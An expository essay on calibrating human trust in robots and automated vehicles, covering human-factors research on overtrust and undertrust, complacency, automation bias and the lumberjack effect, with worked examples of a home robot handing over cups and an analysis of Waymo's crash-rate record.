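# Designing for calibrated rather than excessive trust in AI systems that act in the physical world

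## What is calibrated trust in a machine?

Trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. Early work on it studied operators of industrial plants, aircraft and ships, who had to choose between using an automatic controller and running a process by hand. People who live with a household robot or ride in a car that steers itself now face a similar choice. They rely on the machine for things it does badly if they trust it too much, and miss out on useful help if they trust it too little.

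A home robot might pick up cups reliably but hand them over badly. Research robots are similarly uneven. In *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2025), a robot's grip was stable enough for a handover in more than 90% of cases, and in all three trials with a cup. Completing the handover is harder. In *R2HandoverSim* (2026), three methods succeeded 60.0%, 63.3% and 73.3% of the time on a real robot arm that passed objects to a seated person.

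Handing over an object is difficult partly because the robot must judge when to let go. Commonly, the gripper opens when a force sensor in the robot's wrist registers an upward pull. *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026) criticises this rule. An accidental touch from below produces the same signal, so the robot may release a cup that nobody is holding. The robot in the paper makes small probing movements up and down, and lets go only if the hand supports the object and resists in both directions. In tests with 12 people and 30 rigid objects, it succeeded 97.5% of the time. A poor handover rate therefore reflects one design at one time, and a software update might change it. For the home robot, we assume a success rate of 95% for grasping and 60% for handing over.

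### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. The agent can be a machine or another person. Reliance is what the person does, such as sending a robot for tea, choosing whether to watch its gripper, or putting a second hand under the mug.

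Other researchers have defined trust differently. When Lee and See wrote, the most widely used definition came from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, who described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. Some authors counted the act of relying as trust itself. Lee and See object that behaviour also depends on other factors, such as workload and self-confidence, so a definition that includes behaviour confuses their effects with the effect of trust. They define trust as the attitude in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

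Trust can be high while reliance is low, because other factors also affect whether people use a machine. Someone who is sure the robot carries cups well will still fetch their own if giving the instruction takes longer than walking to the kitchen. They may also trust themselves more than the robot. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people were more confident in themselves than in an automatic system that performed exactly as well as they did.

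People can also rely on a machine they don't trust. A person with a broken wrist may think the robot clumsy but use it every day because they can't make tea without it. People also rely on faulty automation when they know about the fault beforehand, presumably because they can work around it. For example, a user who expects the gripper to open early keeps a hand under the cup. Usage counts measure reliance, so a manufacturer cannot infer from them how much customers trust a robot.

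A machine's trustworthiness is how far it merits reliance in a given context, which depends on the stakes as well as the success rate. Suppose a robot handing someone a cup saves one unit of effort if it succeeds and does *c* units of harm if it drops the cup. At a 60% success rate, relying on the robot is worthwhile on average only if 0.6 is greater than 0.4*c*, that is, if a drop does less than 1.5 units of harm. With the same robot and success rate, reliance is easily justified for an empty plastic beaker but not for a mug of scalding tea held over someone's lap.

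### Trust plotted against capability

The idea of calibrating trust in machines goes back to Bonnie Muir, who in 1987 treated trust as something designers should help users adjust. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) summarises her proposals that designers should make a machine's trustworthiness easier to perceive, help users revise the criteria by which they judge it, help them divide tasks with the machine, and correct poorly calibrated trust. This aim differs from raising trust so that people will adopt a technology.

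Lee and See drew the idea as a diagram with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical. Calibrated trust is the diagonal, where the two match. The area above it is overtrust, and the area below it is what they call distrust and others call undertrust.

A user who has seen the robot pick up dozens of cups might now trust it at 90% for everything. (Treating trust as an expected success rate is a simplification, since an attitude has no natural percentage scale, but trust and capability must share a scale for the diagonal to make sense.) This user is 5 points below the diagonal for grasping, which does little harm, but 30 points above it for handover. They expect 81 of 100 requests for a cup to succeed (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), but if the two steps fail independently, 57 do. Five requests fail at the pick-up and 38 at the handover, where the user expected nine failures.

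The error also changes which risks look acceptable. At 90% trust, relying on a handover seems worthwhile as long as a drop does less than nine units of harm, but the true limit is 1.5. The user will therefore wrongly hand the robot any cup whose loss would do between 1.5 and nine units of harm.

The robot's mean success rate across the two functions is 77.5%. A person who trusted it at 77.5% for both would be calibrated for the robot as a whole, but would still overtrust one function and undertrust the other by 17.5 points each. Lee and See therefore add two more properties of good trust, resolution and specificity.

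| User | Trust in grasping (true rate 95%) | Trust in handover (true rate 60%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | Handover overtrusted by 30 points |
| B | 77.5% | 77.5% | Right on average, wrong on each function |
| C | 80% | 75% | Right order, poor resolution |
| D | 95% | 60% | Calibrated for each function |

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes different levels of capability. User C knows that handover is the weaker function, but C's trust in the two functions differs by only 5 points when their capability differs by 35. That 5-point difference is too small to change what C does with a hot drink.

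Functional specificity is how closely trust follows the particular function in use. Users A and B have none, since each holds a single opinion of "the robot". But Lee and See report that, in simulated process plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. They add that the degree of specificity depends on people's goals and the information they receive. Unlike a plant's separate controllers, a household robot has one body and often one name, which may make it harder for users to separate a good opinion of its grip from a poor opinion of its release.

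Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows the machine's capability at the present moment. Wet glass or low sun in the camera might halve the robot's handover rate for an afternoon, and a user with high temporal specificity would become more careful for that afternoon only. Actual trust lags. Lee and Moray, whose 1994 experiments Lee and See review, found that a first-order differential equation could describe the change: trust moves quickly at first and then ever more slowly towards its new level. In its simplest form, after *n* handovers,

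T(n) = W + (T₀ − W)e^(−n/τ)

where T₀ is the starting trust, W the level that the machine's new performance warrants, and τ the time constant. A small τ means high temporal specificity. If an update raised the robot's handover rate from 60% to 97.5%, a user who started at 60% with a τ of ten handovers would have reached about 84% after ten of them, and would still be undertrusting the machine. Lee and Moray's equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. It presupposes that the person goes on using the machine. Someone who gave up on the robot before the update gets no evidence that it has improved.

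Assessing calibration in this sense always requires measuring the machine's performance as well as the person's trust. Beltrão and colleagues, who surveyed people about facial recognition and biometric payment, suggest that trust should generally be moderate to high and treat "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible overtrust. The warning is sensible, but a fixed range cannot show whether anyone is calibrated, because near-complete trust is about right for this robot's grasp and much too high for its handover.

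### Misuse, disuse and the person who watches

In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance goes wrong: misuse, which is overreliance, and disuse, which is the neglect or underuse of automation. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, although the person with the broken wrist shows that this doesn't always happen. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

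Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and designers often cause these by ignoring how rare the hazard is. Suppose the home robot's arm endangers someone once in 1,000 movements, and its alarm catches every such case but also sounds on 2% of safe movements. About 20 of every 21 alarms will then be false. A user who starts ignoring the alarm is right that it is usually false, but will miss the real warning. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, which they attribute to designers and managers.

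Complacency means monitoring a machine less because it has usually worked. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Lee and See describe a partial remedy from a flight simulation, in which giving a monitoring task back to the person for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later automation failures. They also report Neville Moray's more charitable view that people who seldom check a reliable machine are weighing the attention that checking takes against the chance of a fault. By that standard, the robot's owner may reasonably look away while it picks up a cup, but not during the handover.

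Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the aid didn't prompt them, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong prompt. If the robot showed a green light for "cup secure" and the user therefore let go of the saucer while the cup was visibly tilting, that would be an error of commission. The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

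*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this is a problem for any design that depends on a human supervisor. Writing mainly about process plants, Bainbridge observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the unreliable operator still leaves that operator the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. The operator must watch the system and take over when it fails. But manual skills decay without use, and a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so it requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. (Lee and See cite a study in which people whose only task was to monitor automation caught almost all its failures, so competing tasks may matter as much as boredom.) She concluded that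 the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She argued that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response because a human can't step in in time, and that if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

### Who supervises an automated car

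For cars, SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) formally classifies the division of work that troubled Bainbridge. It sorts driving automation into six levels according to the roles of the person and the system. Levels 2, 3 and 4 raise the hardest questions of trust.

At Level 2 the automation steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises throughout, watching the road and responding to what the system cannot recognise. People often call this driver assistance, but SAE International calls it partial driving automation and uses "driver assistance" for Level 1. At Level 3 the automation does all the driving within stated conditions. The person need not supervise but has to be ready to take over when the system requests it or when the vehicle evidently fails. At Level 4 the automation also performs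 the fallback, a defined behaviour, such as pulling over and waiting, for situations in which it cannot safely continue. Nobody on board has to respond, so the vehicle can operate without a driver within the stated conditions.

The level applies to the feature in use, and one car can have features at different levels. A car with a Level 4 motorway feature may need its driver again at the exit, so a person who trusts "the car" as a whole is in the same position as user A with the robot. The levels also describe what the design expects of people, whatever they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road under Level 2 automation still has the driver's role. The standard sets no performance requirements, so a passenger can learn from a Level 4 label who is supposed to handle a failure, but not how often failures occur.

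## Why does a machine that acts need a different kind of trust from one that advises?

A wrong recommendation does no harm until somebody follows it. If a diagnostic program suggests the wrong disease, a doctor can check the suggestion against the patient's symptoms, reject it, and still accept the program's next one. Someone who sends a household robot for tea can't review each movement this way, because they consented to all of them when they sent it. If the robot lets go of the mug too early, they have to notice the mistake, decide what to do, and act before the tea lands to prevent a scald.

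Under Lee and See's definition, the owner's trust and the doctor's are the same kind of attitude, but they have to be right about different things. The doctor judges one suggestion and can examine it. The owner has to judge how the robot will behave in situations that haven't come up yet, and how well they would cope if it failed. An owner who knows the robot's exact failure rate can still misjudge their own ability to step in.

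### Cooperation and delegation

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 publications and found machines in two main roles. In cooperation, a decision aid gives a person information or a prompt, which the person can follow or reject. Examples include aids for screening luggage, diagnosing patients and spotting potholes. In delegation, the machine replaces the human operator and works mostly on its own. Most delegation studies concerned automated vehicles, although in one an automatic player took over a game of Pong.

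Wischnewski and colleagues argue that delegation requires more trust because users no longer choose whether to follow each decision and have to accept or reject the system as a whole. The last point is slightly too strong, since a driver can switch off automatic steering before a difficult junction, and a robot's owner can let it fetch cups but forbid it to hand over hot ones. Within each function or situation, though, the person still accepts a series of actions in advance. The owner can't approve or reject each grip on a mug without standing next to the robot.

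The survey found many online and laboratory studies but no field studies. Its findings about delegation therefore come from simulators and games, where mistakes don't injure anyone.

### The four stages of automation

Many designs lie between pure advice and pure action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) classifies them by the functions the machine takes over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. When a robot passes someone a cup, it reads its camera and the force sensor in its wrist, infers from those readings whether the person's hand supports the cup, decides to let go, and opens the gripper.

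Designers can set the level of automation separately at each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic. A robot might work out whether the hand supports the cup but open its gripper only when the person says "now". A remote-controlled arm carries out movements that a person has chosen. An advisory system stops after the third stage. The hardest trust problems come from systems that perform both the third and fourth stages, because no human choice then separates the machine's interpretation of the scene from its movement.

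### Noticing an error in time

Human supervision of an acting system works only if a person can notice an error, understand it and respond before it does harm. If a mug slips from a robot's grip 30 centimetres above someone's lap, it lands in about a quarter of a second. Even a very attentive owner can do little in that time, and would have needed to see earlier that the grip looked wrong. An owner has plenty of time to stop a robot vacuum cleaner heading for a closed door, and reacting late does little harm.

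Supervisors also tend to know less about what is going on than people who do the job themselves. Human factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. Bainbridge explained that it is hard to regain quickly because people who run a process by hand carry in their heads predictions and decisions that took time to build up, and a supervisor who suddenly takes over starts without them.

Time pressure affects people who receive advice as well. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Each time, half of the images had a time limit. The researchers measured reliance as

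R = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

where I is the expert's initial estimate, A the AI's estimate and F the expert's final one. An expert who moved from 40% to 50% after the AI suggested 60% would score 0.5. The experts relied more on the AI when time was limited, a statistically significant difference. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of consultations its wrong estimate overturned a judgement that had been correct. Such reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

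Other experiments suggest the opposite. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on decision support in emergency medicine, cites one in which people accepted AI recommendations more readily when they had more time. Whichever way time pressure affects acceptance, a recommendation has no effect if the person runs out of time to act on it, whereas a moving machine carries on unless somebody stops it.

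This is worse when a robot's mistake can't be undone, as when it scalds someone rather than putting a cup on the wrong shelf. Advice can also lead to something irreversible, such as an operation, but the surgeon performs it and knows beforehand when to check. A robot's owner may not know which of its many movements needs checking.

Bystanders never chose to rely on the machine. A patient usually doesn't choose the diagnostic program either, but a doctor stands between the program and the patient, while there may be nobody between a delivery robot and a pedestrian. The user may also ignore bystanders when deciding whether to rely on the machine. Suppose the home robot hands over cups successfully 60% of the time. Each success saves its owner one unit of effort, while each drop does one unit of harm to the owner and four to a child sitting underneath. For the owner, the average gain of 0.6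 units exceeds the average loss of 0.4. Including the child raises the average loss to 2 units. The owner could have perfectly calibrated trust and still expose the child to an unjustified risk. The child can't switch the robot off and has little except its movement to judge it by, which is one reason to make that movement easy to interpret.

### How a more reliable machine can do more harm

Reliability and supervision interact, and a simple model shows how. Expected harm per hour is

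L = λ × m × H

where λ is the number of failures per hour, m the chance that the supervisor misses a failure, and H the harm that a missed failure does. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a machine fails once in 100 hours and its supervisor misses 1% of the failures. On average, one harmful failure then occurs every 10,000 hours. The manufacturer improves the machine until it fails only once in 1,000 hours, but the supervisor, who now rarely sees a failure, starts to miss 20% of them. A harmful failure now occurs every 5,000 hours. The machine has become ten times as reliable, and the expected harm has doubled.

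| Failure rate | Failures missed | Harmful failures per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 1% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 5% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 10% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 20% | 2 |
| 1 in 20,000 hours | 100% | 0.5 |

Harm doubles because the miss rate grows twentyfold while the failure rate falls only tenfold. If the supervisor missed fewer than 10% of failures after the improvement, harm would fall. Because the miss rate can't exceed 100%, a machine in this example that fails less than once in 10,000 hours does less harm with nobody watching than the original did with a very attentive supervisor. Smaller improvements may increase harm.

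Three further assumptions affect the result. The model treats a caught failure as harmless. If each caught failure did 1% as much harm as a missed one, the improvement would raise expected harm by less than 5%, because the old machine's frequent failures would add to its total. The model also holds the hours of use constant. If people used the improved machine twice as much, harm per year would quadruple. Finally, it holds H constant, although a machine that slowed down or stopped by itself when it detected a fault might do less harm even when its supervisor noticed nothing.

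The 20% is invented, but there is some evidence that trust raises the miss rate. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) found that doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. If a more accurate program raised doctors' trust from the lower level to the higher one, it would need to make less than about a third as many errors for them to accept fewer wrong diagnoses. This comparison doesn't establish how fast trust grows as a machine improves, or how often someone watching a robot would miss a fault.

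### Performance after the automation fails

Linda Onnasch and three colleagues looked for this trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over later stages of the task, or more of the work within a stage. Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1.

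More automation correlated with better routine performance (τ = 0.51) and, less clearly, with lower workload (−0.24). It also correlated with poorer situation awareness (−0.29) and with poorer performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). This pattern is known as the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. It was especially strong in an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues with a simulated robotic arm, where routine performance rose and situation awareness fell as the degree of automation increased.

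The trade-off was strongest where automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action oneself helps to maintain situation awareness. If so, some of that awareness is lost before a machine moves anything, because a program that recommends a single treatment has already selected an action. The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear, from their individual figures, to have measured performance after a breakdown.

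Most of the 18 experiments used students, and critics doubted that the results would hold for professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews on realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and they found no effect on workload or on performance after a failure. They had already argued that complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks are a poor basis for predictions about complex systems.

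Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the nuclear study had tested something else. The automation guided crews through procedures and kept working while a valve in the plant failed. They also objected that the awareness measure captured whether operators knew which readings mattered, but might have missed whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the study might have been too small to detect a difference in failure performance. The crews' own ratings did suggest that higher automation left them more out of touch.

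The objection about the valve matters most for robots and cars. A working automatic guide may help a crew deal with a broken valve, but someone supervising a machine that acts must also cope when the machine itself is wrong. The objection removes a counterexample but adds no evidence from professionals, and Wickens and colleagues leave open whether the effect holds in real workplaces. Balfe et al.'s *Impact of Automation* also gives reason for caution. In a complex control task, perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruption, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. Designers would do best to treat the trade-off as a risk to test for in each design, because its size outside the laboratory is unknown.

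### Correcting reliance on advice

Most of the recent experiments on correcting reliance involve AI that gives advice, where designers can put a remedy between the recommendation and the decision. One such remedy is to show people how sure the AI is, but the results are mixed. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists displays of AI uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers that included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the wording.

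Explanations can make people follow an AI more without making them better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. Some saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of data, an explanation in ordinary language, or both. The researchers counted reliance as appropriate when someone followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with overall advice alone to 63.1% with the separate advice, 63.9% with explanations and 66.9% with both.

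The improvement came from people following the AI more often. Across the four groups, participants overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they were only modestly able to tell the two apart. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, more than any group did. This score treats accepting wrong advice as no worse than rejecting correct advice, which makes it a poor guide for a robot whose mistakes can injure people.

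*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about teaching. When the AI showed only a wrong label, the tutors answered 66.0% of questions incorrectly and the online participants 75.5%. In every format, including those with written reasoning or highlighted text, people shown wrong suggestions did worse than a control group that saw no AI suggestions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

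Another approach, cognitive forcing, interrupts automatic acceptance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" in medicine and aviation. A designer might make users commit to their own answer first, or ask them why the AI could be wrong. The 2026 review rates the approach as effective, but the versions that reduce overreliance most also tend to frustrate people. In an experiment with 373 participants cited in *AI Watchdog*, three forcing methods failed to reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

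Srinivasan and Thomason tested an AI adviser that changed its explanations according to the user's trust. Each participant worked through 30 problems, either science questions or, for doctors, diagnoses. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's advice, answered again, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust. The system gave reasons why its advice might be wrong when trust was high, and reasons supporting its advice when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

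In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at rejecting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. Higher stakes didn't reliably make participants more careful. Those with more at stake tended to defer more to wrong advice, although the difference between the groups was not significant.

### Remedies when there is no pause

Several of these remedies fail once a machine is moving. Pausing to think doesn't help when a mug falls in a quarter of a second. People can't commit to their own answer first if the machine acts before they have formed one. An explanation still has to make checking easier than doing the task, but the supervisor must also understand it before the harm occurs, while watching the machine.

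A designer can move the pause to the moment when a person delegates the task. Before setting off, the robot could ask whether to hand over the hot mug or leave it on a table, giving its owner time to consider the robot's record with hot drinks. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which information about an automated vehicle's capabilities and limitations reduced accidents when the vehicle had low capability. The information increased trust in both the high- and low-capability vehicles, so it can't have reduced accidents by lowering trust in the weaker one. Drivers may instead have learned when to step in.

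Displays can also keep a person aware of the situation while the machine acts, so that they need less time to understand an error. Slides from NASA recommend this transparency to reduce the problems that follow when highly automated systems fail. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three tests with licensed crews in nuclear simulators. In the first two, showing crews what the automation of individual components was doing appeared to improve their performance. The results differed in the third, where automation took control of plant operations and had its own displays. The third test is the closest to delegating a whole task, so robot designers can't assume that the benefits seen in the first two will carry over.

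### Cases between advice and action

A car's navigation aid only gives advice, but a driver who turns as soon as they hear "turn left" skips the check that makes advice safer than action. Wischnewski and colleagues note that cooperation can shift towards delegation in this way when users become passive, usually because they trust the system too much. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, go further, treating acting on any outside advice as a form of delegation. They argue that when a tool offers one option and the user can only accept or reject it, the AI effectively makes the choice.

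Benk and Sokol describe a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a thunderstorm approaching. A route-finding tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but the hiker who takes it finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but its recommendation did not show which route was safer in a storm. Benk and Sokol conclude that calibrating trust works for well-defined problems but is too narrow when people are still working out what they want or what could happen. Many physical tasks have clear failures, such as a dropped cup, but a command like "take me the best way" is ambiguous in the same way as the hiker's question.

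Even a driver who follows every satnav instruction is better placed to catch a mistake than a passenger in a car that drives the route itself. The driver has to make each turn, so they are likely to be looking at the road and can refuse an instruction that would take them past a no-entry sign. If they do nothing, the car doesn't turn. A robot lawnmower acts by itself, but if it messages its owner an hour before it starts, the owner has as much time to reject the plan as they would with advice, provided they read the message. If they don't, the mower starts anyway, and the safety of anyone on the lawn depends on what it can detect.

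## On what grounds should an autonomous machine be trusted?

Before the lawnmower starts, its owner needs evidence to decide whether to trust it. Lee and See sort this evidence into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does now and has done before, including how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it for that. An owner might trust the mower because it has cut the grass for two summers without trouble, because they know its blades stop when the body tilts, or because its maker designed it for gardens where children play.

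People judge each other by ability, integrity and benevolence, and they judge machines in a similar way. Shoshana Zuboff, who studied workers adapting to new technology in the 1980s, found that their trust was based first on trial and error, then on understanding how the equipment worked, and finally on something like faith. Lee and See add that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile. For example, a robot mower's owner whose only evidence is two good summers can't make sense of the first shredded hosepipe. An owner who knows that the mower can't detect anything lower than its bumper will move the hose and go on trusting the machine near taller objects such as flowerpots.

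People also infer one kind of evidence from another, and these inferences can be wrong. A mower may never have touched a child's foot because its sensor is excellent, or because no child has come near it.

### Trust that changes when the machine does

Evidence can produce the right level of trust by accident. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Alon Jacovi and three colleagues call trust warranted if the machine's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they imagine a change in the machine's capability and ask whether the person's trust would change as a result. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adopts the distinction between warranted and unwarranted trust and points out that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

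Suppose a home robot's owner expects it to succeed in picking up cups 95% of the time, but only because it has a friendly face. If 95% is the true rate, the owner's trust is calibrated but unwarranted. If a worn motor then cuts the rate to 70%, the face stays the same, so the owner overtrusts the robot by 25 percentage points. An owner who had reached the 95% estimate by counting the robot's successes and failures would notice the change, though perhaps slowly.

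Jacovi and colleagues also treat trust as being about something specific, which they call a contract. The robot's contract might be to hold a mug until a hand supports it. The review warns that something unrelated to a machine's ability, such as a confident sentence in the manual, can lead people to believe the machine will fulfil its contract.

### What trouble-free miles can prove

Personal experience looks like the best-warranted ground of all, since the machine's own behaviour produces it. For rare failures it is surprisingly weak. Suppose a car's automation makes one serious error per 1,000 miles on average, and the errors are independent. The chance that a driver sees none in 500 miles is

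(1 − 1/1,000)^500 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

About 61% of this car's drivers will reach 500 miles without seeing an error, just as they would in a car that never errs. After 1,000 miles, 37% will still have seen none.

The same formula gives the failure rates that a clean record can rule out. A machine that fails at a rate of p per mile has a probability of about e^(−pn) of completing n miles without a failure. Setting this to 5% gives p = 2.996/n, so n failure-free miles rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. After 500 such miles, the driver can rule out an error rate above one in 167 miles. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 miles takes 3,000 miles, or more if an error occurs along the way. By the same rule, a robot that has made 100 handovers without scalding anyone could still scald someone in nearly 3% of handovers.

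Even this overstates what a driver can learn from experience, because it assumes that the driver notices every error, that the software stays the same and that the miles are representative. Someone who commutes along one road, for example, can drive 3,000 miles and see only the same few junctions.

No individual has enough experience to judge a driverless fleet's death rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same 3/n rule, the fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate was no higher. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root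 of the number of deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, gives the 2024 rate from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, as 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, which reduces the 275 million miles to about 252 million.

### The record of a driverless fleet

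Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
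| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

In the first row, Waymo had about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The record does not yet settle the question about deaths. The 252 million miles would be enough only if nobody had died in them. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and accepts that it has not driven far enough to test fatal crashes separately.

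Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires, and data on human drivers from police records and mileage estimates. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a typical crash involves 1.8 vehicles and comparing one fleet's crashed cars with everybody else's crashes would make the fleet look worse than it is. Waymo corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74%. It makes no such correction for the other two outcomes, which probably understates its advantage there.

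*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used a different method and got a similar answer. It examined 977 incidents involving Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024 and counted those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the door. Doubtful cases were included. By this count, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

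The judgement is subjective, and the mileage figures still come from Waymo because no national rule requires companies to disclose them. But the two studies handle unreported crashes so differently that under-reporting is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Both studies also found that the advantage varies. In Waymo's data, injury crashes at junctions are 96% below the human rate, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it. Teoh and colleagues found a 76% reduction in Phoenix, a 35% reduction in San Francisco and a 3% increase in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. They found no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence. Human drivers in the same areas would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a one-in-three chance of avoiding any.

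### Criticisms of the record

In 2023, when companies were citing 5 million miles of testing, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2023) told San Francisco's transport authority that proving that their vehicles save lives would take more than 100 million miles. He remains unconvinced by the mileage accumulated since. *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), a podcast episode, lists objections that more miles alone won't answer.

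One objection is that a car with nobody in it has fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California are without a passenger. In the insurance institute's sample, 81% of the empty cars' crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its car, and that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard. Airbag crashes fell by the same 82%, so empty cars probably account for only a small part of the result.

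Waymo's crash figures only partly address the concern that its cars endanger other people by stopping or braking unexpectedly. They include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary Waymo, but leave out those in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police records would not list an untouched car either. If a van swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, for example, the injury isn't counted against the Waymo. The figures for human drivers have the same gap, so the comparison is fair only if driverless cars cause such crashes no more often than people do.

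How safe a fleet looks also depends on which drivers it is compared with. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". That average is the right baseline for a city that wants to know how robotaxis affect its injury figures. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, careful friend needs a different baseline, but Waymo explains that nobody has the mileage data to calculate crash rates for unimpaired drivers alone.

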